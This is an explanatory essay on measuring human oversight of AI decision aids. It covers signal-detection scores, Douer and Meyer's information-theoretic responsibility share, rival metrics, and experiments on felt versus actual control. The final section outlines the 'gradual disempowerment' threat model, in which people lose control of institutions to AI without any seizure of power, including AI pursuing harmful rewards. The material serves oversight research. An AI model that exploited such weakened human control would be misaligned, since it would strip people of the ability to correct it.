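*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the standard formulas for separating a person's ability to tell the difference from their general readiness to respond:

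sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Anna's hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, so her sensitivity is about 2.5. Ben's rates are both 20%, so his sensitivity is zero, the same as if he had chosen his overrides at random. A high criterion means that a reviewer seldom overrides. Ben's criterion is 0.84 and Anna's is 0.40. If managers told Ben to override more often, his criterion would fall, but he would be no better at finding mistakes.

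Better information might help the official. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, notes that reviewers can miss problems because of a poor interface, too little time or inadequate training. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* used sensitivity and criterion to study how the design of an AI aid affects people's decisions. The study randomly assigned participants, 290 of whom remained after exclusions, to one of five conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a way to explore other interpretations, or a way to explore the evidence without a recommendation. An office could compare versions of its caseworkers' screen in the same way.

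Researchers define these terms differently. In *Beyond AI advice*, a "hit" means accepting correct advice after first disagreeing with it, and a "false alarm" means accepting wrong advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a "hit" means detecting a theme in the material, not an error by the AI. Anyone comparing scores across studies has to check the definitions first.

A good score on test files may also not carry over to ordinary work, where errors are rarer. Suppose Anna reviews 1,000 real files, 20 of which the software got wrong. At the same rates as in the test, she would correct 16 of those but wrongly change 49 of the 980 correct ones, leaving 53 mistakes instead of 20. She may well become more cautious when errors are rare, but the office would have to check. It would also have to decide whether the two kinds of mistake matter equally, since missing a wrongful payment costs the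 office money, while a needless investigation may leave an applicant without income.

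## Can the human share in decisions be expressed as a number?

A caseworker's sensitivity score shows how well they find the software's mistakes. Managers may also want to know how much of the outcome comes from the caseworkers. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of this share, from 0 to 1, based on information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. An office can estimate this share from ordinary logs, without an experiment.

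### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy is a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time falls in between, at about 0.72 bits, since someone who always guesses heads will usually be right. For an outcome *Z*, the formula is

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

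The sum runs over every possible result *z*. The term −log₂ *p*(*z*) measures how surprising a result is, since it is larger for rarer results, and entropy is the average surprise.

In the benefits office, *Z* is whether the caseworkers investigate a file. They investigate 194 of the 200 flagged files and 8 of the other 800, or 202 in total. For someone who picks a file without seeing whether it has a flag, the uncertainty is

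*H*(*Z*) = −0.202 log₂ 0.202 − 0.798 log₂ 0.798 ≈ 0.726 bits

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains once one knows something else, in this case the recommendation *Y*. Caseworkers clear only 3% of flagged files, which leaves 0.194 bits of uncertainty about a flagged file. They investigate 1% of the others, which leaves 0.081 bits. Weighting these by the number of files gives

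*H*(*Z*|*Y*) = 0.2 × 0.194 + 0.8 × 0.081 ≈ 0.104 bits

### The caseworkers' share

Douer and Meyer define the human causal share as the entropy of the outcome given everything the automation did, divided by the entropy of the outcome:

human causal share = *H*(*Z* | automation) / *H*(*Z*)

For the benefits office, the human share is 0.104 / 0.726, or about 0.14. A share of 1 means the outcome is statistically independent of the automation, and a share of 0 means knowing what the automation did is enough to predict every outcome.

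One advantage of the share over the override rate is that it depends on how much there was to decide. Suppose the software flagged only 20 of the 1,000 files, and caseworkers again cleared 6 flagged files and investigated 8 unflagged ones. The override rate would still be 1.4%, but the share would be about 0.55 because those overrides would affect a large part of a short list of investigations.

"Everything the automation did" covers the data it collected, its analysis and the action it chose. The calculation above uses only the flags, so 0.14 is an upper limit. If the office also logged the scores, and caseworkers mostly cleared flagged files with low scores, the scores would explain some of the overrides and the share would fall. A caseworker who applied a fixed rule to the same data as the software would have a share of 0, even if their rule was different from the software's.

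The number also describes only the caseworkers' share. Managers set the threshold and developers chose the proxy objective, but the formula counts the effects of their choices as part of the automation. The 14% is therefore not the total human share in what the office does.

### A weapon operator with the final word

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a simplified weapon system that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or as "noise", meaning something that resembles a target but should not be attacked. An operator combines the classification with their own observation and decides whether to attack. The operator can overrule the system by attacking an object classified as noise or by not attacking one classified as a target.

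The calculation assumes nearly ideal conditions, in which the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and observes something the machine does not. For example, the operator may see what an object looks like while the machine measures its electromagnetic signature. Douer and Meyer also assume at first that the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. In their numerical example, 20% of the objects are targets.

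A rational operator uses two standards of evidence. If the machine has reported a target, a fairly weak sign is enough to justify an attack; if it has reported noise, the operator needs a much stronger one. As the machine becomes more accurate, these standards move further apart and the operator's own observation changes fewer decisions. The share therefore depends largely on how the machine's sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from noise) compares with the operator's:

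| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Human causal share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 1 |
| Equal, and both low | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Equal, and both high | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| More than double | Below 0.2 |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The human share can rise when the operator's values differ from those built into the machine. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the share is below 0.1 when the two apply similar standards. It rises to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the operator requires more than ten times as much evidence as the machine before attacking, or less than a tenth as much. An operator who considers killing a civilian far worse than the designers did has good reason to rely less on the machine, however accurate it is.

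Douer and Meyer conclude that policies requiring a "human in the loop" are misleading, because a person can have an important role and full authority yet hardly affect what happens. If something goes wrong, that person may still take the blame. The human share is the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or attacks unless the operator stops it, because the operator receives the same information in both cases. But this comparison ignores time pressure, one of the main objections to leaving a person merely "on the loop".

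The analysis is a convincing argument that authority does not guarantee influence, but a less convincing one about control, because the operator in the model has a low share precisely when they are making the best use of a better instrument. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful human control requires the human to have some causal responsibility, and the only human in their weapon model is the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow a system to track the reasons of commanders or designers rather than the operator's, so they could accept a low share for the operator if the tracing condition were also met.

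Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, found a human share of exactly 0 for a task in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts an automatic cleaning process. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and then the detergent ruins the milk. Operators estimate that without the sensor they can tell whether a tank is empty about 90% of the time. But even if an operator believes after an alert that the tank still holds milk, the chance that it is empty is 99.8%.

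Checking a tank that turns out to be empty costs about 750 shekels in lost production, while cleaning one that still contains milk costs about 5,040 on average. When an operator doubts an alert, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking the tank and 11 for cleaning it without checking. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's share in the decision zero. This figure describes an ideal operator, because the researchers did not record how often real operators went to check. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested the model in a laboratory and found that the model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' measured share and with the responsibility they felt.

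### Random reversals and silent experts

The formula gives some odd results when people do not behave like the ideal operator. The table applies it to different ways of handling the same 1,000 recommendations.

| What the caseworkers do | Flagged files investigated | Other files investigated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depart from 14 recommendations | 194 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 0.14 |
| Reverse 30% of recommendations at random | 140 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 0.92 |
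| Judge every file independently and always agree | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0 |
| Approve everything unread | 200 of 200 | 0 of 800 | 0 |
| Do the opposite of every recommendation | 0 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 0 |

Caseworkers who reverse recommendations at random get the highest score without exercising any judgement. The recommendations leave unexplained 0.881 of the 0.958 bits of uncertainty about their decisions. Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no "internal noise", so they attribute everything the automation leaves unexplained to the person. In a real office, some of it will come from fatigue, slips of the mouse or differences between colleagues. An office that rewarded a high share would encourage arbitrary decisions. Measuring sensitivity as well would reveal the problem, because random reversals have a sensitivity of zero.

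An expert who reads every file carefully and always reaches the same conclusion as the software gets a score of 0, the same as someone who never opens a file. Douer and Meyer could defend this result because they set out to measure the human's unique contribution, and the outcomes would have been the same without the expert. But the score reflects only the expert's effect on past recommendations, not what the expert would do with a bad one. Managers who removed the expert because of this score would lose their protection against a faulty update.

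The formula also cannot distinguish the two offices from the randomised test. One defers to the recommendations and the other decides independently, but each departed from 14 recommendations in ordinary work. Both score 0.14 because the formula uses only how often each recommendation and decision occurred together. With one recommendation and one decision per file, the human share equals 1 minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of statistical association, and association does not show whether the recommendations caused the decisions. If the auditor applied the formula to the files with randomly placed flags instead, the deferring office would still score 0.14, but the independent office would score 1.

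### When the software keeps learning

Douer and Meyer's formula requires a stationary process, in which the probabilities stay the same over time. The process must also be ergodic, meaning that a long enough record of it reveals those probabilities. With a self-learning system, the process is not stationary whenever retraining changes which files the system flags or how caseworkers respond.

Suppose the caseworkers investigate all 200 flagged files in January and no others, for a share of 0. A bad retraining then makes the flags useless. In June the caseworkers ignore them and investigate 20% of the flagged files and 20% of the rest, for a share of 1. An auditor who combined the two months would find that caseworkers investigated 60% of flagged files and 10% of the others. The share would be about 0.79, which matches neither month nor their average of 0.5.

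Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly to see whether it settles. This could work for an office that retrains its model once a year and calculates a separate share for each version. With monthly retraining, each estimate would depend on very few departures. If caseworkers happened to make 10 departures in a month instead of 14, the share would be about 0.11, and with 18 it would be about 0.17. Small changes from month to month would therefore mean little. Under continuous learning, there may be no stable period to measure.

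Retraining can also make the share misleading. If developers train the model on the caseworkers' decisions, including their overrides, it will get better at predicting what they would decide. Caseworkers will then override it less often and the share will move towards 0, even though their judgement now shapes the flags more than before.

### Judging a single past decision

An average share does little to help someone investigate one decision that went wrong. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) opens with the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and senior managers resigned. Whether they deserved blame depends partly on how reliable such warnings were and what else people knew at the time.

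The paper offers three retrospective measures. One is the original formula applied to records of repeated past decisions. It has the same faults as before, although an investigator can choose a period when the system and its users were stable.

Another measures how much of the information behind a single decision came from the person. It compares three estimates of the probabilities: one from the system's information alone, one from the person's own information alone, and one that combines them correctly. The share is

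*D*(combined, system) / [*D*(combined, system) + *D*(combined, person)]

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the combined estimate matches the person's own, the system added nothing and the person's share is 1.

In Douer and Meyer's example, 20% of cases are real signals, and a warning system reports a signal. Given the system's accuracy, the chance that the signal is real is 72%. Based only on what the person has seen, the chance would be 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, which is much closer to the person's estimate, so the person's share in the decision is 0.79.

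The remaining measure scores how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew:

reasonableness = *e*^(expected value of the chosen action) / *e*^(expected value of the best action)

In the example, a correct decision is worth 10 points, a false alarm costs 10 and a missed signal costs 20. Rejecting the warning has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6, while accepting it has an expected value of −8.4. Rejecting it therefore scores 1 and accepting it scores almost 0. The person rejects the warning and loses 20 points because the signal is real, but rejecting it was the right decision on the evidence.

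These measures fix some of the faults. An expert whose own evidence implies the same probability as the software's gets a share of 0.5 instead of 0, and one with stronger evidence pointing the same way gets more. Caseworkers who reverse recommendations at random would usually score low on reasonableness when they went against clear evidence.

It is still difficult to tell a caseworker who defers to the flag from one who judges independently. If an investigator knows that a caseworker never opened the file, that caseworker contributed no information and has a share of 0. But the ordinary log does not show what a caseworker read or noticed. Douer and Meyer also calculate how a rational person would have combined the evidence, so a caseworker who opened the file, saw strong evidence and followed the flag without thinking would get credit for information they did not use.

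Another weakness of the reasonableness score is that it depends on the units used for payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's close cases, the slightly worse action scores 0.78. If someone multiplied all the payoffs by ten, for instance by counting in smaller units of money, the same action would score less than 0.1. An office would have to fix the scale before comparing decisions.

### Rival measures

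George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, define contribution differently, by counting how many safe moves one road user leaves another. For example, a driver might have six safe moves if a second car followed the norms, but only five after what it actually does. The second car's score is then (6 − 5) / 6, or about 0.17. George and colleagues consider information-theoretic measures such as ResQu better suited to abstract situations than to traffic, where even standing still affects others.

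Their measure has a similar difficulty with agreement. Suppose two pedestrians each block the same two of a robot's six possible moves. If either one had stayed out of the way, the other would still have blocked both moves, so each scores 0. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, solve this by scoring the pedestrians together, which gives (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33. The expert who agrees with the flag is like one of these pedestrians, since either the flag or the expert's own reading would have been enough to start an investigation. The group measure covers only movement in space, but an office could apply the same idea by asking what would have happened with neither the flag nor the expert's reading.

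Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measure what the person's input explains, rather than what the machine's output leaves unexplained, as Douer and Meyer do. They calculate how improbable a text would be from an AI model given no instructions, and how improbable it is given the person's input. If the improbability is 400 bits without the input and 300 bits with it, the human contribution is (400 − 300) / 400, or 0.25. They tested the measure on 1,500 pairs of texts whose scores differed by more than 0.1. In about 96% of the pairs, human annotators judged that the text with the higher score contained more human contribution.

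In the benefits office, this approach would give full credit to the expert who always agrees, because the expert's first judgement predicts every outcome. The flag would also get full credit, for the same reason. When people and software have the same information, their contributions overlap and need not add up to 1. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes a coefficient for this overlap and separates it from how well people use any new information the AI provides.

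Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure mistakes instead of shares. They compare how often a bad outcome occurs when people and an AI system work together with how often it would occur if people decided alone. If caseworkers alone would get 50 of 1,000 files wrong and caseworkers with software get 80 wrong, introducing the software has a blameworthiness of 0.03. Qi and colleagues reduce this figure if the software also saves money. Random reversals would no longer count in the reviewers' favor, because they would add mistakes. But the office would need to know how its caseworkers perform without the software. The method is also designed for systems that pass only uncertain cases to a person, and it provides little information about reviewers whom the AI's answer has misled.

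Studies of reliance on AI advice measure whether people follow it when they should. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews their methods. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish one case from another, much as signal detection theory does.

Many of these studies record a person's decision both before and after the advice. Without the first decision, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains, researchers cannot separate reliance from an outcome that would have happened anyway. Caseworkers rely on the software too much when they abandon a correct decision for a wrong recommendation, and too little when they keep a wrong decision despite a correct recommendation. But *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance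 when the first decision and the advice are the same, which would exclude most files in an office where caseworkers and software usually agree.

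## Does feeling in control mean having control?

The benefits office could most easily learn how much its caseworkers influence decisions by asking them, but their answers are useful only if people can judge their own influence. Three experiments have compared people's reports of their influence with their behaviour as they inspected factory goods, allocated hospital beds or drove a partly automated car. The reports followed behaviour fairly closely in the factory task, but not in the other two.

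### Inspectors who should have listened to the machine

For *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer recruited 60 students in Tel Aviv, most of them from the engineering faculty, to act as quality-control inspectors. In each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so some errors were unavoidable. A red or green square showed an automatic system's classification of the item. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They saw immediately whether each decision was correct.

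Half the students had an easy version, in which they could be right about 87% of the time unaided. The others had a hard version, in which they could be right about 69% of the time unaided. Every student made 100 decisions with a system that was right 87% of the time and 100 with one that was right 69% of the time.

In a second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version with two systems that were equally good at telling the items apart. One used a threshold that suited the students' payoffs. The other rejected items far more readily, so it caught almost every defective item but also marked 65% of the intact ones as defective.

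Douer and Meyer calculated three figures for each condition. The theoretical share is what their model predicts for an ideal inspector, and the measured share comes from the students' actual decisions. The subjective figure is the students' average answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about how much they had relied on the system. Answers were scored so that a higher number means the student reported playing a larger part.

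| Student alone | System | Theoretical share | Measured share | Subjective rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% right | 69% right | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| 69% right | 87% right | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |
| 87% right | 69% right | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| 87% right | 87% right | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| 69% right (second experiment) | Suitable threshold | 0.12 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 69% right (second experiment) | Rejects too readily | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4.2 |

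Students took on more than the model's recommended share in every condition but one, where the difference was tiny. The excess was greatest when students who were weak inspectors had a good system. In the first experiment, these students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by copying the system's decisions.

Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability compared with the system's. However, the weak inspectors in the second experiment rated the better-suited system's ability at 5.9 out of 7 and their own at 4.1. They seem to have known that the system was better and still given its verdicts too little weight. Some of the excess may also have come from inconsistency, which the formula counts as the person's contribution.

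Across the six conditions, the average subjective ratings rose and fell with the average measured shares, with a correlation of 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their contribution quite accurately. This is good evidence that people can tell, on average, when their contribution matters and when it doesn't. It is weaker evidence about any individual, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. There is also no way to tell whether a rating of 2.5 is the right one for a share of 0.46.

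The ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the students had done with it. Douer and Meyer modelled statistically how the experimental conditions affected the ratings, and in both experiments the strongest effect came through the students' opinion of the system. These students could form a sound opinion because they saw the correct answer after every decision. A caseworker who seldom learns whether a flag was right may take her opinion of the software from its supplier or her manager, and that opinion may then affect how much influence she feels she has.

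Other people may judge that influence differently. At the Israeli cheese factory where an ideal operator's share was zero, Douer and colleagues told five employees about an operator who obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. A sample of five people at one factory is weak evidence, but a benefits office could easily get opposite answers depending on whether it surveyed only its managers or only its caseworkers.

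### Three kinds of control in a hospital

A person can feel in control of software that breaks the rules, or follow the rules without feeling in control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, therefore divide meaningful human control into three components:

- Subjective control is a person's experience of directing what the people and software do together.
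- Normative control is the ability to make them comply with rules from an outside authority, such as medical guidelines.
- Moral control is the ability to make them act in line with the person's own moral values.

They tried to measure all three in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared running out of beds for Covid patients. Twenty-one people without medical training played a doctor in a computer simulation. In each round they had to send 16 patients to intensive care (three beds), a ward (six beds) or home. Everyone first did a round alone, then three more in random order, each with a different role for a software agent. In one, the agent gave statistics and advice, and the participant decided. In another, the participant assigned some patients to the agent and decided the rest. In the third, the agent decided every case, following the guidelines and the values the participant had stated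 beforehand.

To measure subjective control, the researchers asked participants whether they kept an overview of patients and beds, whether they felt time pressure, and whether their decisions were appropriate and distributed care well. They also showed each participant four randomly chosen decisions again and asked how content they were with them. For normative control, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience judged which decisions would comply with the guidelines for each patient. For moral control, participants said whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect who got a bed, and in which direction. The researchers then scored each decision +1 if it fitted those values, −1 if it conflicted with them and 0 otherwise.

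| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Subjective: self-rated control | No significant difference between the rounds |
| Subjective: contentment with decisions | Lowest when the agent decided alone, but not significantly |
| Normative: compliance with guidelines | Highest when participant and agent divided the patients, then with advice; lower when the agent or the participant worked alone |
| Moral: fit with stated values | Close to zero in every round |

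Van den Bosch and colleagues report in their summary that participants were able to exercise more control when the agent advised them or took some of the patients. The compliance figures support this, but the direct ratings of control do not. Participants also found the fully autonomous agent less believable and felt less moral burden when it decided. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference in the control ratings, so it does not show that people feel equally in control under all three designs.

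The questions were part of the problem, because someone with no influence over the agent could still agree that it had distributed care well. Participants also reported a good overview and little time pressure, yet they found the task difficult, and some told the experimenter they worried about whether they had done the right thing.

The moral measure failed altogether. Even the autonomous agent, which the researchers had programmed with each participant's stated values, scored −0.14 on average. Van den Bosch and colleagues think a few direct questions did not make people reflect deeply enough on what they valued. Another likely reason is that symptoms and the shortage of beds decided most cases, so marital status had little effect.

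### Why obeying the guidelines proves little

Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance a weak measure of normative control because a system might follow the rules by coincidence. They add that sustained compliance is generally a sign of control. Sustained compliance makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the person or the software is responsible.

Suppose the benefits office has written guidelines on which files to investigate, and the software's recommendations comply with them 95% of the time. A caseworker who approves every recommendation without reading the file will also comply 95% of the time, and so may a colleague who reads each file. As with override rates, years of good results would not distinguish the two, but a faulty model or planted errors would.

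Measuring control by compliance can also make people seem to have less control than they do. Some participants in the triage study deliberately sent a very sick but fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to save an intensive-care bed for someone who might need it more. These decisions counted as violations because the nurse had judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A caseworker who postpones a doubtful investigation to deal with a more urgent one might lose marks in the same way.

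The difficulty is clearest in the round without software. Participants made every decision themselves, so they had as much power over the outcome as the simulation allowed, but they complied with the guidelines least. Lack of practice may explain part of this result, because everyone did that round first.

### The car that seemed to understand

Drivers get more immediate evidence of their influence than people who process files, because they can feel the steering wheel resist. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly from Delft University of Technology. They wore virtual-reality headsets and overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. The car kept a constant speed, so they could only steer.

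Drivers shared the steering with the automation in two ways. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time and could push against each other. Under traded control, the automation steered until the driver applied more than a small force. The driver then had sole control until they eased off for more than a second. Each person drove once manually and four times in each mode. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

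After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, for example that they had had sufficient control. At the end they described good and bad experiences in a written questionnaire. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between the ratings and what the drivers did:

| Rating | Behaviour expected with a high rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Fast reactions, gentle steering, few steering corrections, smooth driving, more time before a possible collision | High ratings went with slower reactions; no clear link with the others |
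| The car understood me | Little conflict between the driver's and the car's steering, few takeovers | Confirmed for conflict only |
| I understood the car | Little conflict, few steering corrections | No clear link |
| We worked together | Little conflict, gentle steering, few steering corrections, few takeovers | No clear link |
| I felt responsible | Many takeovers, large departures from the car's planned path | No clear link |

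The only prediction that held was that drivers would feel the car understood them when it did not push against them (p = 0.001). This was the study's clearest match between feeling and behaviour, but the drivers' belief was mistaken. The car followed a recorded path with fixed settings and did not adjust to individual drivers.

The link between slow reactions and a sense of control is harder to interpret. Drivers who felt in control may have relaxed and reacted late. George and colleagues doubt this, because people reacted faster under shared control and also tended to rate their control higher in that mode. They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. However, their analysis held the mode constant, so relaxing could still explain differences between drives in the same mode. The link could also be due to chance (p = 0.014), since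 testing 15 predictions gives a fair chance of finding a false one.

The written answers help explain why totals for a whole drive were such poor predictors. Drivers remembered particular moments, such as the wheel forcing them the wrong way or the car returning to its lane too early. They said they felt in control because they always had access to the wheel and could easily override the car. An average over 100 seconds of driving would hide most of the moments drivers remembered, and an annual override rate could hide similar moments in an office.

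Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. The researchers had told the drivers to intervene if the car behaved unsafely, so the ratings may largely reflect that instruction. A caseworker who signs 1,000 decisions may likewise feel responsible for all of them, regardless of how much she influenced them.

### From simulators to case files

The experiments show that how much control people feel can differ from how much they exercise. Nothing about an office would prevent this, so the finding applies there too. However, the experiments are probably not a good guide to how large the difference would be in an office, or even to whether people there would overestimate or underestimate their control.

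The Tel Aviv students relied too little on a good system, while Polish job-centre staff openly changed fewer than 4% of profiles. The students had no caseload to clear and no manager who disliked overrides. They also learned within seconds whether they had been right, whereas a caseworker may wait months for an appeal to reveal a mistake and may never hear about a wrongful payment.

The simulations were also short. A driver spent about 14 minutes on the main drives and a triage participant saw 64 patients, while a caseworker may handle hundreds of files a month for years. Long experience could teach her where the software goes wrong, or lead her to stop checking it. George and colleagues had warned their drivers that the automation might fail, which would have kept them more alert than a caseworker whose software had worked well all year.

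The triage study is the closest to office work because participants applied ambiguous guidelines to individual people and had too few places for everyone. But it had the least informative subjective measures of the three studies, which is a reason to design a staff survey differently.

### What to ask the staff

People asked a general question such as "Do you feel in control of your decisions?" may answer with their opinion of the software or their sense of duty. Van den Bosch and colleagues also came to doubt rating scales that rely on people remembering how a past decision felt. They recommend recreating the situation, having the person make the decision again and then asking open questions about it.

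The benefits office could adapt this by showing each caseworker a few of their own files from the past week, chosen at random, and asking about those. Where possible, it should compare the answers with other evidence:

| Question about a particular file | Evidence to compare |
|---|---|
| What did you read before you decided? | The log of documents opened |
| What would you have decided without the flag? | Decisions on similar files with the flags removed |
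| Did you disagree with the flag but follow it anyway? If so, why? | Usually none, since the log shows only agreement |
| Could you have decided differently, and what would have happened if you had? | Time allowed, and how managers responded to past overrides |
| If the flag was wrong, whom did you tell, and what changed? | Fault reports and later versions of the software |

The best reason to run a survey is to ask about silent disagreement, because only the caseworker knows the answer. Staff are unlikely to admit to it if their managers can see who said what, so someone outside the line of management should collect the responses.

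The survey should also ask caseworkers, in separate questions, how much they affected the result and how much blame they would expect if it were wrong. If most report little influence but expect most of the blame, the office has a problem even if every decision was correct. Asking managers the same questions would show whether they misjudge their staff in the same way that some people at the cheese factory seemed to misjudge the operator.

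Suppose 20 caseworkers answer questions about four files each. They say they read the applicant's letter before deciding in 70 of the 80 cases, but the log shows they opened it in only 45. At least 25 answers are wrong, perhaps because the caseworkers misremembered, so the office should be cautious about the answers it cannot check. If the log showed 68 cases, the office could trust those answers more, but it would still need some files without flags to find out whether reading the letter made any difference.

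## Can an institution lose control while people still review its decisions?

Suppose the logs and test files confirm what the benefits office's caseworkers said in the survey, that they read every letter, form their own view and override the flags when they disagree. The office could still be unable to change what the process does as a whole, because Chin and colleagues' definition implies that controlling a single decision is different from controlling the process behind it.

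### Four abilities an office can lose

An office can review every file after it has lost the ability to change the software's objective, notice drift, do the work without the software, or leave the supplier. Each loss has a sign that an auditor could look for:

| Ability | How the office might lose it | Sign to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the objective | Only the supplier can retrain the model | Time from a manager's decision to the first files handled under it |
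| Notice drift | Each caseworker sees a few files and nobody compares this year's flags with last year's | Time from a fault to the first report of it |
| Work without the software | Experienced investigators leave, and their successors have always had flags | Speed and accuracy with the software switched off |
| Leave the supplier | The supplier keeps the data, the model and the documentation | Time and cost for someone else to reproduce last month's flags |

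These signs are suggestions, and an office would have to decide what counts as too slow or too inaccurate. Suppose the managers conclude that 80 of the 200 files flagged each month are harmless and decide to raise the threshold. If the supplier will make the change only in its next release, three months away, caseworkers will meanwhile review 240 files that their managers no longer suspect. However, a quick change is a good sign only if the right person approved it, which an office can't ensure if anyone there can move the threshold.

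Past faults can show how quickly the office notices drift. If an update went wrong on 1 March and the first report came on 20 April, nobody noticed for 50 days.

To test whether staff can work without the software, the office could give ten caseworkers the same 100 closed files without the software's flags, including 20 wrongful claims that investigators have since confirmed. Suppose the caseworkers find an average of 16, but only 11 in a set of equally difficult files two years later. If the five longest-serving caseworkers now average 15 and the five newest average 7, the office will probably lose the skill when the older staff retire. The office should also check whether it has enough people, because even excellent investigators can't handle the full caseload if there are too few of them. Amsterdam could stop its welfare pilot partly because its caseworkers could still screen applications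 themselves.

### Lost skill and dependence on suppliers

An institution can lose knowledge of its own rules without using machine learning, as happened with the Dutch tax and child-benefit systems. The Dutch case is good evidence of lost knowledge, but it does not show how well officials would have decided cases by hand.

The evidence that people lose skills by relying on AI is weaker. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that programmers who use AI understand their code less well, and that sustained reliance can erode their ability to check what the AI produces. But the work it cites on eroded skills proposes a conceptual framework, and the paper did not test anyone's skills.

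Skills could also decline before software can replace them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms and workers have less reason to invest in training for tasks they expect AI to take over. A benefits office that expects to automate investigations in five years might stop training investigators now, and would then need the software more. This is an argument about incentives, but an office could check it against its own training budget and recruitment.

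Dependence on a supplier is easier to document because contracts state who owns the data and the model. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that the supplier often owns them. The supplier can be another public body, as the labour ministry was for Poland's job centres.

*Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) describes the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly whose rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they could largely decide how and when repairs happened, which gave them considerable power over the factories. Crozier concluded that strict rules shift discretion to whoever can deal with the remaining uncertainty, rather than eliminating it.

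If only the supplier can retrain the benefits office's model, people still control the process, but they work for the supplier. This calls for a different remedy from a process that nobody can change. The office could negotiate for the data and documentation, or pay a second firm to learn the system.

### When institutions need people less

Kulveit and colleagues apply a similar concern to whole societies. They describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which people lose influence over economies, cultures and states without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six premises:

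1. Large social systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work and judgement.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
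4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company that gains economic power can use it to change regulations.
6. If several systems drift together, people could lose the ability to influence outcomes or even to secure what they need to survive.

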